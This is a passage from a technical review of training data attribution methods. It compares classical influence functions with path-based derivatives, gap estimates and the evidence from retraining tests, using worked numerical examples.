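An eigenvector of a constant Hessian is a direction in which the loss has a fixed curvature $c$. In that direction, a shift that occurred at time $\tau$ has changed by a factor of $e^{-c(T-\tau)}$ when training ends. A steady pull therefore builds up to the pull multiplied by

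$$\int_0^Te^{-c(T-\tau)}d\tau=\frac{1-e^{-cT}}{c},$$

or by $T$ if $c$ is zero. The classical formula uses $1/c$ instead. For $T=10$ the factors are:

| Curvature | Factor along the path | Classical factor | Weight of the first moment relative to the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.00005 |
| 0.01 | 9.52 | 100 | 0.90 |
| 0 | 10.00 | undefined | 1 |
| −0.5 | 294.83 | −2 | 148 |

With positive curvature, the early part of the path affects the derivative less and less as training continues. This effect fades quickly in directions of high curvature, where the final weights are enough to compute the derivative. In a direction with curvature 0.01, it would take a training time of several hundred to fade, and after a time of 10 the classical factor is about ten times too large.

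In a flat direction, nothing pulls the parameters back, so a shift early in training remains in full at the end. In a direction of negative curvature, early shifts are amplified, and the classical factor has the wrong sign. The true response also stops being proportional to the weight once the response grows large, which a derivative cannot capture.

The factor for positive and zero curvature helps to explain damping, which adds a constant $\mu$ to every curvature before inverting. In *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) derive the same factor for a stretch of training whose gradients and Hessian have stable statistics, with $T$ equal to the learning rate times the number of steps. They note that it is close to a damped inverse Hessian. If $\mu=1/T$, the damped factor $1/(c+\mu)$ equals $T$ in a flat direction and is at most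 about a quarter too small in any direction with positive curvature. The length of training therefore sets a natural scale for damping, and experimenters need not treat it only as a numerical fix. Bae and colleagues use the result to approximate a whole run by a few such stretches.

When the Hessian changes along the path, its eigenvectors usually change too, and the single exponential no longer works. *Let the Target Select for Itself* (2026), which concerns the choice of training data, uses a transition matrix $\Phi(T,\tau)$ instead. This matrix turns a small shift of the parameters at time $\tau$ into the resulting shift at time $T$, so that

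$$\mathsf J_{ij}=\frac1n\int_0^Tg_i^\top\,\Phi(T,\tau)\,\nabla\ell_j(w(\tau))\,d\tau.$$

The forward equation multiplies $\Phi$ by the training gradients on its right, and the backward equation multiplies it by the final gradient on its left. *Let the Target Select for Itself* leaves out $\Phi$, on the grounds that it takes too much computation, and compares the gradients of the two examples at each point of the path. This treats every direction as flat. For the 6 in the running example, such a score keeps growing by 3 per unit of time once the constant has settled, whereas $\mathsf J_{66}$ settles at 3.

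### Convergence without a constant Hessian

The derivation above assumed a constant Hessian, but *Distributional Training Data Attribution* proves a similar limit without that assumption. The proof requires gradient flow to approach a local minimum fast enough that its distance from the minimum has a finite integral over time. It also requires that the Hessian and gradients vary smoothly, and that the gradient of example $j$ at the minimum has no component along flat directions. Under these conditions, the parameter derivative converges to the classical influence, computed with the pseudoinverse of the Hessian, plus a vector in the flat directions.

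That extra vector depends on the history of the run. Example $j$ may have pulled along a flat direction earlier in training, and the effect remains even if the pull is gone by the end. For generalised linear models, such as linear and logistic regression, the extra vector is always zero. If example $j$ still pulls along a flat direction at the minimum, the derivative grows without limit, as the factor $T$ in the table suggests. Mlodozeniec et al. expect it to diverge at a saddle point too, because an arbitrarily small change in the loss there can change where training ends up.

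They prove the same limit for stochastic gradient descent with a suitably shrinking learning rate. They also test it on a small network that predicts the strength of concrete. Late in training, the effects computed along the path had a correlation of about 0.9 with those from the classical formula. The measurements depended very little on the flat directions, so the history that the classical formula loses hardly mattered in this test. This is evidence that the two derivatives agree, but it doesn't show how well either predicts retraining.

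The classical formula is therefore a limit of the reweighting derivative under conditions much weaker than convexity. Litman and Guo describe their work as a generalisation of influence functions. That description is fair for this derivative but not for the exact displacement, which requires a second run.

### The centred trace as an estimate of the gap

Deleting example $i$ also raises the weight of every other example by a fraction $1/(n-1)$. To first order, the loss on example $i$ therefore rises by

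$$\mathsf J_{ii}-\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\ne i}\mathsf J_{ij}.$$

Averaging this over $i$ gives

$$\frac{1}{n-1}\operatorname{tr}(\mathsf JC),\qquad C=I-\frac1n\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top,$$

where the trace is the sum of the diagonal entries and $\mathbf 1$ is the vector of ones. Multiplying by $C$ subtracts the average of each row from its entries, hence the name centred trace. Litman and Guo add it to the training loss as an estimate of the population risk, so the centred trace itself is an estimate of the gap.

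In the running example at convergence, the diagonal entries add up to 4.67 and the rows sum to zero, so the centred trace is $4.67/2$, or 2.33. This matches the expected gap calculated from the sample variance.

The centring removes the effect of slower training. Downweighting every example by a fraction $\lambda$ has the same effect as stopping at time $(1-\lambda)T$. The derivatives $v_j(T)$ therefore add up to $T\nabla L_S(w(T))$, and

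$$\operatorname{tr}(\mathsf JC)=\operatorname{tr}\mathsf J-T\,\|\nabla L_S(w(T))\|^2.$$

The correction needs only one gradient, taken at the end of the run. At $T=1$ in the running example, it lowers the trace from 4.17 to 2.95, which gives an estimate of 1.47. The expected gap at that time is also 1.47, because the constant has covered 63% of the distance to the mean and the gap is proportionally smaller.

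Litman and Guo's corollary on estimating the gap instead uses $\frac1n\operatorname{tr}\mathsf J$, which they call the "centered trace estimator", although the formula contains no centring. At convergence, this uncentred version gives 1.56 in the running example. The two versions then differ only by the factor $n/(n-1)$, which is negligible for large $n$. If training stops early, the difference can persist however large $n$ is. With many labels that have a mean of 3 and a variance of 7, the uncentred version is 28% too high at $T=1$.

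### The remainder

Litman and Guo write that the centred trace is "an unbiased estimate" of the gap. Their corollary does not show this. Let $q_i(\lambda)$ be the final loss on example $i$ after training with its own weight reduced by $\lambda$. The corollary states that

$$q_i(1)-q_i(0)=\mathsf J_{ii}+\int_0^1(1-\lambda)\,q_i''(\lambda)\,d\lambda.$$

The integral is a second-order remainder, and computing it would require runs at other weights. Litman and Guo also include a remainder when they derive the centred version from cross-validation, so they state their formulas more carefully than the claim.

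At convergence in the running example, the true average rise under deletion is 2.92. The remainder is 1.36 for the uncentred version and 0.58 for the centred one. Deletion overstates the expected gap at convergence by exactly 0.58, so dropping the centred remainder also happens to correct for the smaller training set. At every stopping time, the centred trace for this model is $(1-e^{-T})/n$ times the usual sample variance. Since the sample variance is unbiased, so is the centred trace.

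This agreement does not extend to models with more parameters. At convergence in a linear regression, $\mathsf J_{ii}$ is the leverage times the squared residual. Suppose that a linear model with $p$ features is correct, the label noise has equal variance everywhere, and all the leverages are equal. The expected centred trace is then $(n-p)/(n-1)$ of the gap, even if we measure the gap with fresh labels at the same inputs. With 50 features and 100 examples, it is about half of the gap. With as many features as examples, the model fits every label exactly, so the residuals and the centred trace are zero, but the gap is not.

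The abstract of *Self-Influence Governs Generalization* (2026) reports a similar loss of accuracy near memorisation. The paper uses a von Mises expansion, a Taylor series for quantities that depend on a whole distribution, whose first-order term is Hampel's influence curve. It finds that average self-influence determines the expected gap to leading order when examples are independent. In experiments, its estimates followed the gap closely for models that generalised well and became conservative near memorisation. "Conservative" presumably means too high, whereas the centred trace for linear regression is too low. The direction of the error therefore seems to depend on the model and the estimator.

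The same paper finds that when several examples come from one parent, as with augmented copies of an image, the gap also depends on how these examples influence each other. In the running example, if every label appears twice, the uncentred estimate at convergence falls from 1.56 to 0.78, because each copy has half the influence. Adding the entries of $\mathsf J$ that link the two copies of each label brings it back to 1.56.

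A first-order estimate also cannot be used to distinguish between forms of cross-validation. Litman and Guo show that leaving out one example at a time or $k$ at a time gives the same centred trace, because the average change of weights points in the same direction. In the running example, leaving out two labels at a time gives a true average rise of 4.67, twice the first-order value. The whole difference from leave-one-out is in the remainder, which grows from 0.58 to 2.33.

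### One backward solve or many?

Litman and Guo write that a "single backward sensitivity solve produces every entry" of the self-influence matrix. But in their theorem, the backward solve for example $i$ starts from $g_i$, the final gradient of that example's own loss, so one solve gives only row $i$ of the matrix, which contains one diagonal entry. *RL-IF* (2026), a method for tracing influence in reinforcement learning, states more precisely that a single backward pass gives the influence of all the training samples on one chosen target.

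The exact diagonal thus takes $n$ solves, one for each example. Each solve multiplies a vector by the Hessian at every step of the path, and each multiplication takes about as much work as computing a gradient. So the whole diagonal takes at least as much computation as retraining the model $n$ times, which would give the actual effects of deletion and not just their derivatives.

The gap estimate needs only the sum of the diagonal entries, and a random method can estimate a sum without computing each term. Hutchinson proposed it in 1990 for smoothing splines. For each example, draw a random sign $s_i$, equal to $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. Then start one backward solve from the signed sum of the final gradients, $\sum_i s_ig_i$. The backward equation is linear, so its solution is $a_s(\tau)=\sum_i s_ia_i(\tau)$. Combining it with the training gradients gives

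$$\frac1n\int_0^Ta_s(\tau)^\top\sum_j(s_j-\bar s)\,\nabla\ell_j(w(\tau))\,d\tau=s^\top\mathsf JC\,s,$$

where $\bar s$ is the average of the signs. The product $s_is_j$ is always 1 when $i=j$, and averages to zero otherwise. The expected value of the right side is therefore $\operatorname{tr}(\mathsf JC)$, and each random draw of signs, or probe, takes one solve. Litman and Guo's general formula already covers this calculation, since it allows any combination of final losses and any combination of weight changes.

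The forward equation is more convenient for the trace because it gives the same number without storing the path. We draw the signs before training begins, follow the effect of the weight changes $s_j-\bar s$ alongside the parameters, and take the inner product with $\sum_i s_ig_i$ at the end.

A single probe can give a very noisy estimate. In the running example at convergence, the four distinct choices of sign give estimates of 0, 0.67, 2.67 and 6, which average 2.33. For a model that fits a single constant to a large training set, one probe has a standard deviation of about 140% of the trace. Averaging 200 probes reduces this to 10%, however many training examples there are. In a model with many parameters, the errors from different directions partly cancel within each probe, so fewer probes should be enough.

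## When linearising at the trained weights loses the path

The classical influence formula and the reweighting derivative agree at the end of a long run that settles at a well-behaved minimum. Both can still be wrong about the effect of removing an example, because they are slopes at the example's full weight and removal takes that weight to zero. An estimate that uses only the final weights can miss what happened earlier in training, and even one that follows the path correctly can miss a large change because it is linear.

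### Training that stops early

When a run stops early, the classical estimate is usually too large, and the reweighting derivative corrects this by using the actual training time. Early stopping also complicates the tests, because experimenters often save computation by continuing from the trained weights without the example instead of restarting. In the running example, with labels 1, 2 and 6, the constant reaches 1.90 at time 1. If we then drop the 6 and train for one more unit of time, the constant falls to 1.65, a change of −0.25. With all three labels, it would have risen to 2.59. The −0.25 therefore combines a rise of 0.70 from extra training with a fall of 0.95 from the missing label.

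### Many equally good solutions

Suppose a linear model has two parameters, both starting at zero, and two training examples. One has features (1, 0) and label 1, and the other has features (1, 1) and label 2. The weights (1, 1) fit both exactly. If we delete the second example and retrain from zero, the second parameter stays at zero and training ends at (1, 0). The prediction for the deleted example falls from 2 to 1, and its loss rises from 0 to 0.5.

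The classical formula predicts no change, because an example that the model fits exactly has zero gradient. The reweighting derivative also goes to zero at convergence, because training eventually reaches (1, 1) for any positive weight on the second example. The outcome changes only when that weight is exactly zero. The second example has leverage 1, and the deletion formula for linear regression also fails in that case.

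After the deletion, every pair of weights (1, b) fits the remaining example, and the starting point determines which pair training reaches. Continuing from (1, 1) would leave the weights unchanged, so the deletion would seem to have no effect. Networks with more parameters than examples have many directions in which the weights can change without affecting the fit to the training data. The generalisation gap depends on the loss of a model trained without the example, here the restarted model.

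### Negative curvature along the way

In a direction of negative curvature, small shifts grow during training and the classical formula has the wrong sign. Damping adds a constant to the curvature in every direction, so it corrects the sign only if the constant is larger than the magnitude of the most negative curvature. Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, found a curvature of about −5 in a ResNet, a common type of image classifier, where a reasonable regularisation strength was about 0.0001. Adding 0.0001 to −5 barely changes it. A constant above 5 would correct the sign, but it would then determine the estimate in every direction of low curvature.

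A run can also pass through negative curvature and finish at a minimum where all curvature is positive. The classical formula then has the right sign but doesn't account for the earlier growth in displacement.

### A removal that sends training to another minimum

Consider a model with one parameter and the training loss

$$L(w)=\tfrac14(w^2-1)^2-0.02w+0.01w.$$

One example contributes a tilt of $-0.02w$, and the rest of the data contributes $+0.01w$. Without the tilts, the loss would have two equally low minima, at −1 and 1, with a hump between them at 0, where training starts.

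With all the data, the loss slopes slightly down to the right at the starting point, so gradient flow moves right and ends at $w = 1.005$. Without the example, the slope reverses and training ends at $w = -1.005$. Removing the example changes $w$ by −2.01.

The classical formula uses the curvature at the trained weight, $3w^2-1 = 2.03$, and the example's gradient, $-0.02$. The predicted change is $-0.02/2.03$, or about $-0.01$. The sign is right, but the size is about 200 times too small.

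The reweighting derivative $v$ follows the whole path:

$$\frac{dv}{dt}=(1-3w^2)\,v-0.02,\qquad v(0)=0.$$

We can compare it with the true change at several stopping times, and also apply the classical formula to the weights at each of those times:

| Training time | $w$ with all data | True change | Reweighting derivative | Classical formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.06 | −0.13 | −0.13 | 0.02 |
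| 4 | 0.48 | −0.95 | −0.75 | 0.06 |
| 6 | 0.98 | −1.95 | −0.12 | −0.01 |
| 10 | 1.00 | −2.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

At time 2 the parameter is still near the top of the hump, where the dynamics are almost linear, so the derivative is nearly exact. The classical formula has the wrong sign there. The derivative is largest in magnitude at about time 4.3, at −0.79. By then $w$ has passed 0.58, where the curvature turns positive. After that, training shrinks every small shift, because runs with slightly different tilts all approach nearly the same minimum.

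Following the path doesn't help at the end of this run, because slightly reducing the example's weight would have almost no effect. Lowering the weight from full to half moves the endpoint only from 1.005 to 1.000, but just below half, the endpoint jumps to −1.000. Higher derivatives at full weight would not reveal the jump either. They would only refine the estimate of the right-hand minimum's new position, 0.995.

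That number is correct if we remove the example after training and continue from the trained weights. Training with all the data takes the parameter to 1.005, and continuing without the example then settles it at 0.995. An experimenter who retrained this way would conclude that the classical formula is almost perfect. Schioppa and colleagues prove a more general version, which holds even if the loss is not convex. If the Hessian at a minimum is invertible, a slightly reweighted loss has a minimum nearby, and the classical formula gives its position to first order. But retraining from the start is not guaranteed to reach that minimum.

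The gap depends on the example's effect on its own loss. Its term $-0.02w$ rises by 0.04 when we retrain from the start without it, but both derivatives predict a rise of 0.0002. Litman and Guo's exact displacement is correct here because it includes a separate term for the run that goes left. Their practical estimate uses only the original run, so it gets this case wrong.

### Examples that matter for a while

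Networks often learn in stages, and an example's effect can change from one stage to the next. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) measures this without computing a Hessian. Lee, Smith and colleagues sample many settings of the weights around a checkpoint, favouring those with low training loss, and compute how the losses on two examples vary together. If the two losses rise and fall together, giving one example more weight lowers the loss on the other.

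Suppose the sampled weights fall into two groups, A and B, which correspond to successive stages of learning. If a share $\pi$ of the samples is in A, the covariance of the losses on examples $i$ and $j$ is

$$\text{average covariance within the groups}+\pi(1-\pi)(a_i-b_i)(a_j-b_j),$$

where $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the average losses on example $i$ in A and B. The last term is largest when the samples split evenly, and for examples whose losses differ most between the stages. It can be large enough to reverse the sign of the total. The classical formula leaves this term out, because it describes the movement of a single minimum and not a shift in the odds between two.

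Lee and colleagues tested this on a two-layer linear network that learns the properties of animals and plants. It learns to separate animals from plants first, then mammals from birds, and then dogs from cats. Training on the dog helps the network learn the sparrow in the first stage but hinders it in the second, when the network has to tell mammals from birds. They found a similar pattern when they retrained the network without the dog and recorded the losses on the other examples throughout training. They also removed examples only during short windows of training, and this had the greatest effect when the window coincided with the peak in measured influence.

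Lee and colleagues then examined Pythia, a family of language models with published checkpoints. They tracked tokens that repeat a pattern from earlier in the text, which a model can predict by copying what followed the first time. The influence of these tokens on one another began to strengthen around step 128 and peaked around step 30,000. Opening and closing delimiters, such as brackets, helped each other very early in training and later hindered each other. The Pythia results involve no retraining, but they also retrained a smaller model, giving the repeated patterns extra weight at different times. The model learned to copy faster when the extra weight came just as this ability was beginning to form than when it came earlier.

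Lee and colleagues warn that methods that add up influence along the training path may hide an example's role, because contributions from different stages can cancel. This cancellation is a problem when the aim is to learn when an example mattered, but not when the aim is to find its effect on the final model, where opposing contributions do offset each other.

The sign reversals also matter less for the generalisation gap than for attribution. In Lee and colleagues' measure, self-influence is the variance of an example's loss, so it can't be negative. An example's effect on its own loss can therefore peak at a transition but can't change sign.

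### Retraining tests from 2020 to 2022

Most of the evidence against classical influence functions in deep learning is several years old. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) began with a network that classified flowers in the Iris dataset and was small enough for them to compute its Hessian exactly. They trained it for 60,000 steps and measured the effect of deleting an example by continuing for 7,500 steps without it. The rank correlation between estimated and measured effects was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and 0.51 without weight decay. In another test, widening the hidden layers from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56.

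For larger networks, they chose a test image with a high loss, deleted each of the 40 most influential training images in turn, and continued training for 6% of the original steps. With weight decay on MNIST, the ordinary correlation was 0.95 for a small convolutional network, 0.83 for the somewhat larger LeNet and 0.24 for the 50-layer ResNet-50. Weight decay did not always help; on CIFAR-10 it lowered the correlation for VGG13, another image classifier, from 0.79 to 0.67. For the small network, the correlations fell considerably when they tested training images with unremarkable influence scores instead of the highest ones.

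Basu and colleagues continued training from the trained weights, so a restart that ends in another minimum can't explain their low correlations. They checked this shortcut against full restarts and found similar results. Other errors must be responsible. On ImageNet, where the correlations were below 0.15, one of these errors was in the measured effects. When Basu and colleagues trained for two more passes without deleting anything, the loss on one of the two test images fell by 0.68, which could easily hide the effect of one training image among 1.2 million.

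In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) replied that the cause of the reported fragility was still unclear. They first verified influence functions in models that satisfy the convexity assumption, then examined the metrics and procedures researchers use for validation.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, had already divided the mismatch with retraining into five parts. They start from a full restart without the example and change one thing at a time until they arrive at the usual estimate:

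| Part of the mismatch | What changes |
|---|---|
| Warm-start gap | Training continues from the trained weights instead of restarting |
| Proximity gap | A penalty, equivalent to damping, keeps the weights near their trained values |
| Non-convergence gap | The trained model's own predictions replace the labels, so that its weights count as a minimum |
| Linearisation error | A first-order formula replaces the remaining optimisation |
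| Solver error | An approximate method replaces exact inversion of the curvature matrix |

They measured each part by how far it moved the model's outputs on the training set, in models ranging from logistic regression to a small language model. All five parts were small for logistic regression. For the neural networks, the first three dominated. In the language model, which they trained for only ten passes to avoid overfitting, the non-convergence gap was the largest.

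The first three changes together define a new training problem, which Bae and colleagues call the proximal Bregman response function. For half the squared error, it finds the weights $w$ that minimise

$$\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n\tfrac12\big(u_j(w)-u_j(w_T)\big)^2-\frac1n\ell_i(w)+\frac{\mu}{2}\|w-w_T\|^2,$$

where $w_T$ is the trained model and $u_j$ is the prediction at example $j$. The first term holds the predictions where they are, the second pushes up the loss on example $i$, and the third is the damping penalty. The influence function is a first-order approximation to the solution.

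The influence function approximates this solution well. Bae and colleagues deleted 20 random examples from a tenth of MNIST, one at a time, and correlated the estimated changes in test loss with the changes measured after three kinds of retraining. For a network with two hidden layers, the correlation was −0.55 with full restarts, 0.22 with continued training and 0.98 with the new problem. For ResNet-20, the correlations were 0.09, 0.02 and 0.81. With only 20 deletions, chance produces correlations of about ±0.2, so the low values are imprecise. The −0.55 correlation probably comes from one or two extreme points, since the rank correlation was 0.01.

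Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately approximate the solution to a different problem from leave-one-out retraining. They suggest that this solution is still useful for finding influential or mislabelled examples. It is less useful for the generalisation gap, which depends on a model that never saw the example, because the problem starts from a model that has already learned the example and pushes the loss on it back up.

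In the running example, solving the new problem at convergence without damping gives a constant of 1.5, the same as deleting the 6. If training stops at time 1, solving the new problem lowers the constant by 2.05, while rerunning training without the 6 and stopping at the same time lowers it by only 0.95.

Bae and colleagues also reached different conclusions from Basu and colleagues about depth and width. They found no strong relationship between depth and the size of the five parts, and a smaller linearisation error in wider networks. The two papers agree that weight decay generally brings the estimates closer to the results of retraining. Bae and colleagues attribute this to weight decay making the training loss behave more like a convex one.

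### Influence that fades with further training

Schioppa and colleagues ask how long a prediction from one checkpoint remains valid. Suppose two runs start from the same weights and differ only by a small change $\varepsilon$ in the weight of an example. If $S$ is the sum of the learning rates so far, which measures training time, they prove that the distance between the two runs is at most

$$C\varepsilon S\,(1+e^{2AS}).$$

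The constant $C$ limits how much the reweighting changes the gradient, and $A$ limits how fast the loss and its gradient vary with the weights. If the distance really grows this quickly, a first-order estimate soon becomes useless.

An upper bound can be far larger than the actual distance. In the running example, the distance between the runs with and without the 6 never exceeds 1.5. In the two-minimum example, the distance grows exponentially at first and then levels off at 2.01. Schioppa and colleagues therefore measured the distance in two real models, a BERT language model fine-tuned to classify film reviews and a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. They gave 16 training examples extra weight and kept the batches and all other random choices the same. In both models the distance grew exponentially, quickly at first and then more slowly.

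They also measured how well influence scores predicted changes in loss. From one checkpoint, they reduced the weight of each of 32 training examples in turn, continued training, and recorded the losses on 16 test examples at every step. For BERT, the correlation between the scores and the measured changes was high after a few steps, but soon fell and then fluctuated around zero. For the ResNet, it started lower and declined steadily. They repeated the experiment nine times with different examples.

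Schioppa and colleagues conclude that influence functions can predict only the effect of a limited number of further training steps, and that retraining from scratch is the wrong way to evaluate them. This seems fair for scores that use a single checkpoint. But these scores contain no information about the later steps, so the experiment doesn't test a derivative that follows the training path through those steps.

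### Averaging over training runs

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* offers the strongest defence of influence functions. It proves that the reweighting derivative approaches the classical formula in long training, except for a component in the flat directions. This result and the fading that Schioppa and colleagues observed can both be true, because the theorem compares the two derivatives with each other, not with the true change. In the two-minimum example, both derivatives give −0.01, while the true change is −2.01.

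The paper also argues that low leave-one-out scores often come from the randomness of training. In its experiment on concrete strength, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was close to zero for single runs but approached 90% when the effects were averaged over hundreds of seeds. A poster for *Distributional Training Data Attribution* concludes that influence functions did badly at leave-one-out because earlier work used too few samples. However, the predictions in the concrete experiment came from unrolled differentiation, which differentiates through the actual training steps with respect to an example's weight. The result therefore shows that leave-one-out effects are measurable and that a path-based method can predict them, but it supports the classical formula only indirectly.

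Averaging over runs also changes the result in the two-minimum case. Suppose each run starts at a random point between −1 and 1. With all the data, runs that start above −0.01 go to the right-hand minimum, and removing the training example raises that threshold to 0.01. The removal therefore sends 1% of runs to the other minimum, a change of −2.01, and moves the rest by −0.01. The average change is −0.03, and the classical formula predicts about a third of it.

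The reweighting derivative averaged over all starting points is also about −0.03, the correct value. Averaging turns the jump between minima into a smooth change in the odds of reaching each one, which a derivative can capture. But two-thirds of this average comes from runs that start almost exactly at −0.01, where the derivative is enormous. At a training time of 10, about one run in 10,000 accounts for nearly all of that two-thirds, and this fraction of runs shrinks exponentially as training gets longer. The average over a hundred runs would therefore almost certainly be about −0.01 instead of −0.03.

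Actual retraining has the opposite difficulty, since it finds the jumps but is noisy. If the runs with and without the example start from independent points, reducing the standard error to the size of the average effect takes about 2,200 runs of each kind. If both use the same starting points, about 44 of each are enough.

Average predictions are still not enough to calculate the gap, because it depends on losses. When the loss is half the squared error, the expected loss on an example is half the squared error of the average prediction plus half the variance of the predictions between runs. Deleting an example can change the variance while leaving the average almost the same, as the paper shows in a one-dimensional regression. The paper also ranked random subsets of training data by how much their removal changed the mean or the variance. The top tenths of the two rankings overlapped by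 8% for the concrete data and 11% for MNIST, about what chance would produce. Of the methods compared, only unrolled differentiation captured the changes in variance.

A second theorem in the paper supports the classical formula without assuming gradient descent. It models the final weights as random draws from a Boltzmann distribution, in which the probability falls exponentially as the loss rises. If the draws concentrate at the lowest loss and the change in a training example's weight is small enough, moving each draw by the classical influence gives the best approximation to the new distribution. Deleting the example entirely may be too large a change. In the two-minimum case, the lowest minimum switches sides once the training example has lost half its weight.

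### A controlled test on language models

Sindlinger and colleagues avoid much of the noise by removing whole groups of examples. They pick a property, such as a grammatical construction or a fact, and find the training sentences that contain it. They then train one GPT-2-type model on all the data and another without those sentences. If only the full model has learned the property, the removed sentences must have been responsible, and a good attribution method should rank them highly.

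The four constructions include reflexives such as "himself" and words such as "anymore" that usually need a negative context. The facts are relations such as the one between Warsaw and Poland. The training sets contained between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens, and each ranking covered a sample of about five million sentences. On average, the sentences with the highest influence scores were relevant, but they didn't always contain the property. The number of relevant sentences and the way they were relevant depended on the property, the size of the model and the approximation to the Hessian.

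A sentence without the property may still have helped the model learn it, so ranking such a sentence highly is not necessarily a mistake. The design also tests only how examples are ranked, not the size of their effects, which is needed to account for the generalisation gap. Sindlinger and colleagues considered methods that follow the training path, which may match leave-one-out retraining more closely, but left them out because they don't scale well to large numbers of queries.

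## How well path-based estimates predict retraining

Random batches, adaptive optimisers and runs too long to store complicate methods that follow the training path. Most researchers therefore test how well these methods predict the change in the final model if we removed the example from one recorded training step, which is a narrower question than leave-one-out.

### Removing an example from one step

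Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, call the answer trajectory-specific leave-one-out, and credit the idea to Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019). Suppose that stochastic gradient descent uses the batch $\mathcal B_k$ at step $k$:

$$w_{k+1}=w_k-\eta_k\sum_{z\in\mathcal B_k}\nabla\ell(w_k,z).$$

If example $j$ is in the batch at step $s$, we leave its gradient out of that step's gradient sum and then continue with the same later batches and learning rates. The resulting change in the final loss on example $i$ is the effect of that single use of $j$.

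Removing $j$ from the whole run means leaving it out of every epoch (pass through the data). The two operations are the same when training makes only one pass, as is common for large language models. Even then, trajectory-specific leave-one-out keeps the random seed and batch order fixed, so it avoids noise between seeds and is easier to predict. It also concerns one particular model, and Wang and colleagues consider that the right focus for anyone about to deploy that model.

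### The discrete formula

Let the weight of example $j$ at step $s$ be $1-\lambda$, and let $v_k$ be the derivative of $w_k$ with respect to $\lambda$ at $\lambda=0$. Nothing changes before step $s$, so

$$v_{s+1}=\eta_s\nabla\ell_j(w_s).$$

At every later step, the derivative changes only because the gradient is now taken at slightly different weights:

$$v_{k+1}=(I-\eta_kH_k)\,v_k,$$

where $H_k$ is the Hessian of the loss summed over the batch. Applying this repeatedly up to the last step and multiplying by the final gradient $g_i$ gives the estimated change in the loss on example $i$:

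$$\eta_s\,g_i^\top\left[\prod_{k=s+1}^{T-1}(I-\eta_kH_k)\right]\nabla\ell_j(w_s),$$

with later steps on the left. This is Hara and colleagues' formula, which they called SGD-influence. For small steps the product approaches the transition matrix $\Phi$ of the continuous version, and summing over all the steps that use example $j$ gives the integral along the path.

In the running example, the labels are 1, 2 and 6. If the model trains on one label at a time, starting from 0 with a learning rate of 0.5, each step moves the constant halfway to the current label. If the order is 6, 1, 2, the constant ends at 2, and skipping the 6 lowers it by 0.75. If the order is 1, 2, 6, the constant ends at 3.63, and skipping the 6 lowers it by 2.38. The formula gives both changes exactly, because the gradient of a squared error is linear in $w$. For a given final model, the classical influence function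 would give the 6 the same score in either position.

The formula is no longer exact when training uses an example more than once. With two passes in the order 6, 1, 2, skipping the 6 both times lowers the constant by 0.69, but the formula's estimates for the two uses add up to only 0.59. The estimate for the first use includes a partial correction from the second step on the 6, but that step is skipped too. The classical formula underestimates the effect of deletion in linear regression for much the same reason.

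### What the practical methods keep

The product contains one matrix for every remaining step, each as large as the Hessian. TracIn (2020) drops the product. It takes the dot product of the gradients of examples $i$ and $j$ each time training uses $j$, and adds up the results. In practice it uses only a few saved checkpoints. This measures how much each step on $j$ lowered the loss on $i$ at the time, but does not account for how later training changed that improvement.

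With one pass through the running example, keeping the 1 before the 2, we can compare TracIn with the full formula for the self-influence of the 6:

| Position of the 6 | Change in the constant without it | Actual rise in loss on the 6 | Full formula | TracIn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −0.75 | 3.28 | 3.00 | 18.00 |
| Second | −1.38 | 5.59 | 4.64 | 15.13 |
| Last | −2.38 | 8.46 | 5.64 | 11.28 |

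TracIn's ordering is backwards. An early step on the 6 makes a large immediate improvement, which the later steps mostly undo.

In *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolling*, Bae, Lin and colleagues present SOURCE, which keeps the product but coarsens it by treating a run as a few segments with stable statistics. Each later segment of $K$ steps, with average Hessian $\bar H$ and learning rate $\eta$, multiplies an earlier shift by about $e^{-\eta K\bar H}$. Three segments and six checkpoints were enough for most of their experiments. With $C$ checkpoints, SOURCE takes about $C$ times as long to compute as an ordinary influence function. It estimates the average effect over random batch orders, so it can be computed without knowing when training used an example.

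Data value embeddings, the method of Wang and colleagues, keep every step and approximate the Hessian instead. They replace each batch's Hessian by a sum of outer products of the examples' loss gradients, which they justify for the cross-entropy loss. (For squared error, this would replace the curvature of 1 in the running example by the squared residual.) Write $E_s(j)$ for the estimated change in the final weights when example $j$ is missing from step $s$. The approximation gives

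$$E_s(j)=\eta_s\nabla\ell_j(w_s)-\eta_s\sum_{k>s}\sum_{z\in\mathcal B_k}\big(\nabla\ell(w_k,z)^\top\nabla\ell_j(w_s)\big)\,E_k(z).$$

One can compute these vectors by working backward from the last training step. Later examples with similar gradients reduce the effect of an earlier one, since the model would have learned much the same thing from them. For example, if a text on quantum computing appears early and many more on the subject follow, removing the first makes little difference.

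Storing full gradients for every example would take far too much space, so Wang and colleagues compress them with random projections and treat the layers as independent. For a language model with 410 million parameters, the vectors took 171 gigabytes. Once the gradients were stored, computing the vectors was about 16 times faster than a leading implementation of influence functions. Explaining a new loss then requires only the gradient of that loss and one inner product per training example.

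MAGIC, which Ilyas and Engstrom introduced in 2025, makes neither simplification. It differentiates the final loss through every update the optimiser made, including changes to the optimiser's internal state. If each update is a smooth function of the previous state, the result is the exact derivative for that run. Apart from rounding, the remaining error comes from using a derivative taken at an example's full weight to predict the effect of removing the example completely.

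SOURCE and data value embeddings both use Hessian approximations with no negative curvature. With ordinary step sizes, these methods can represent how training shrinks an early shift in the parameters but not how it amplifies one, whereas MAGIC can represent both.

### The classical formula from identical checkpoints

Wang and colleagues also recover the classical influence function from the product formula. Suppose the weights and the Hessian are the same at every step, the learning rate is constant, and training uses example $j$ once, at a step chosen uniformly at random. Averaging the formula over that step gives a geometric series, the discrete counterpart of the integral in the continuous derivation. For long runs, the series has the same limit as the integral if every direction has positive curvature and the steps are small.

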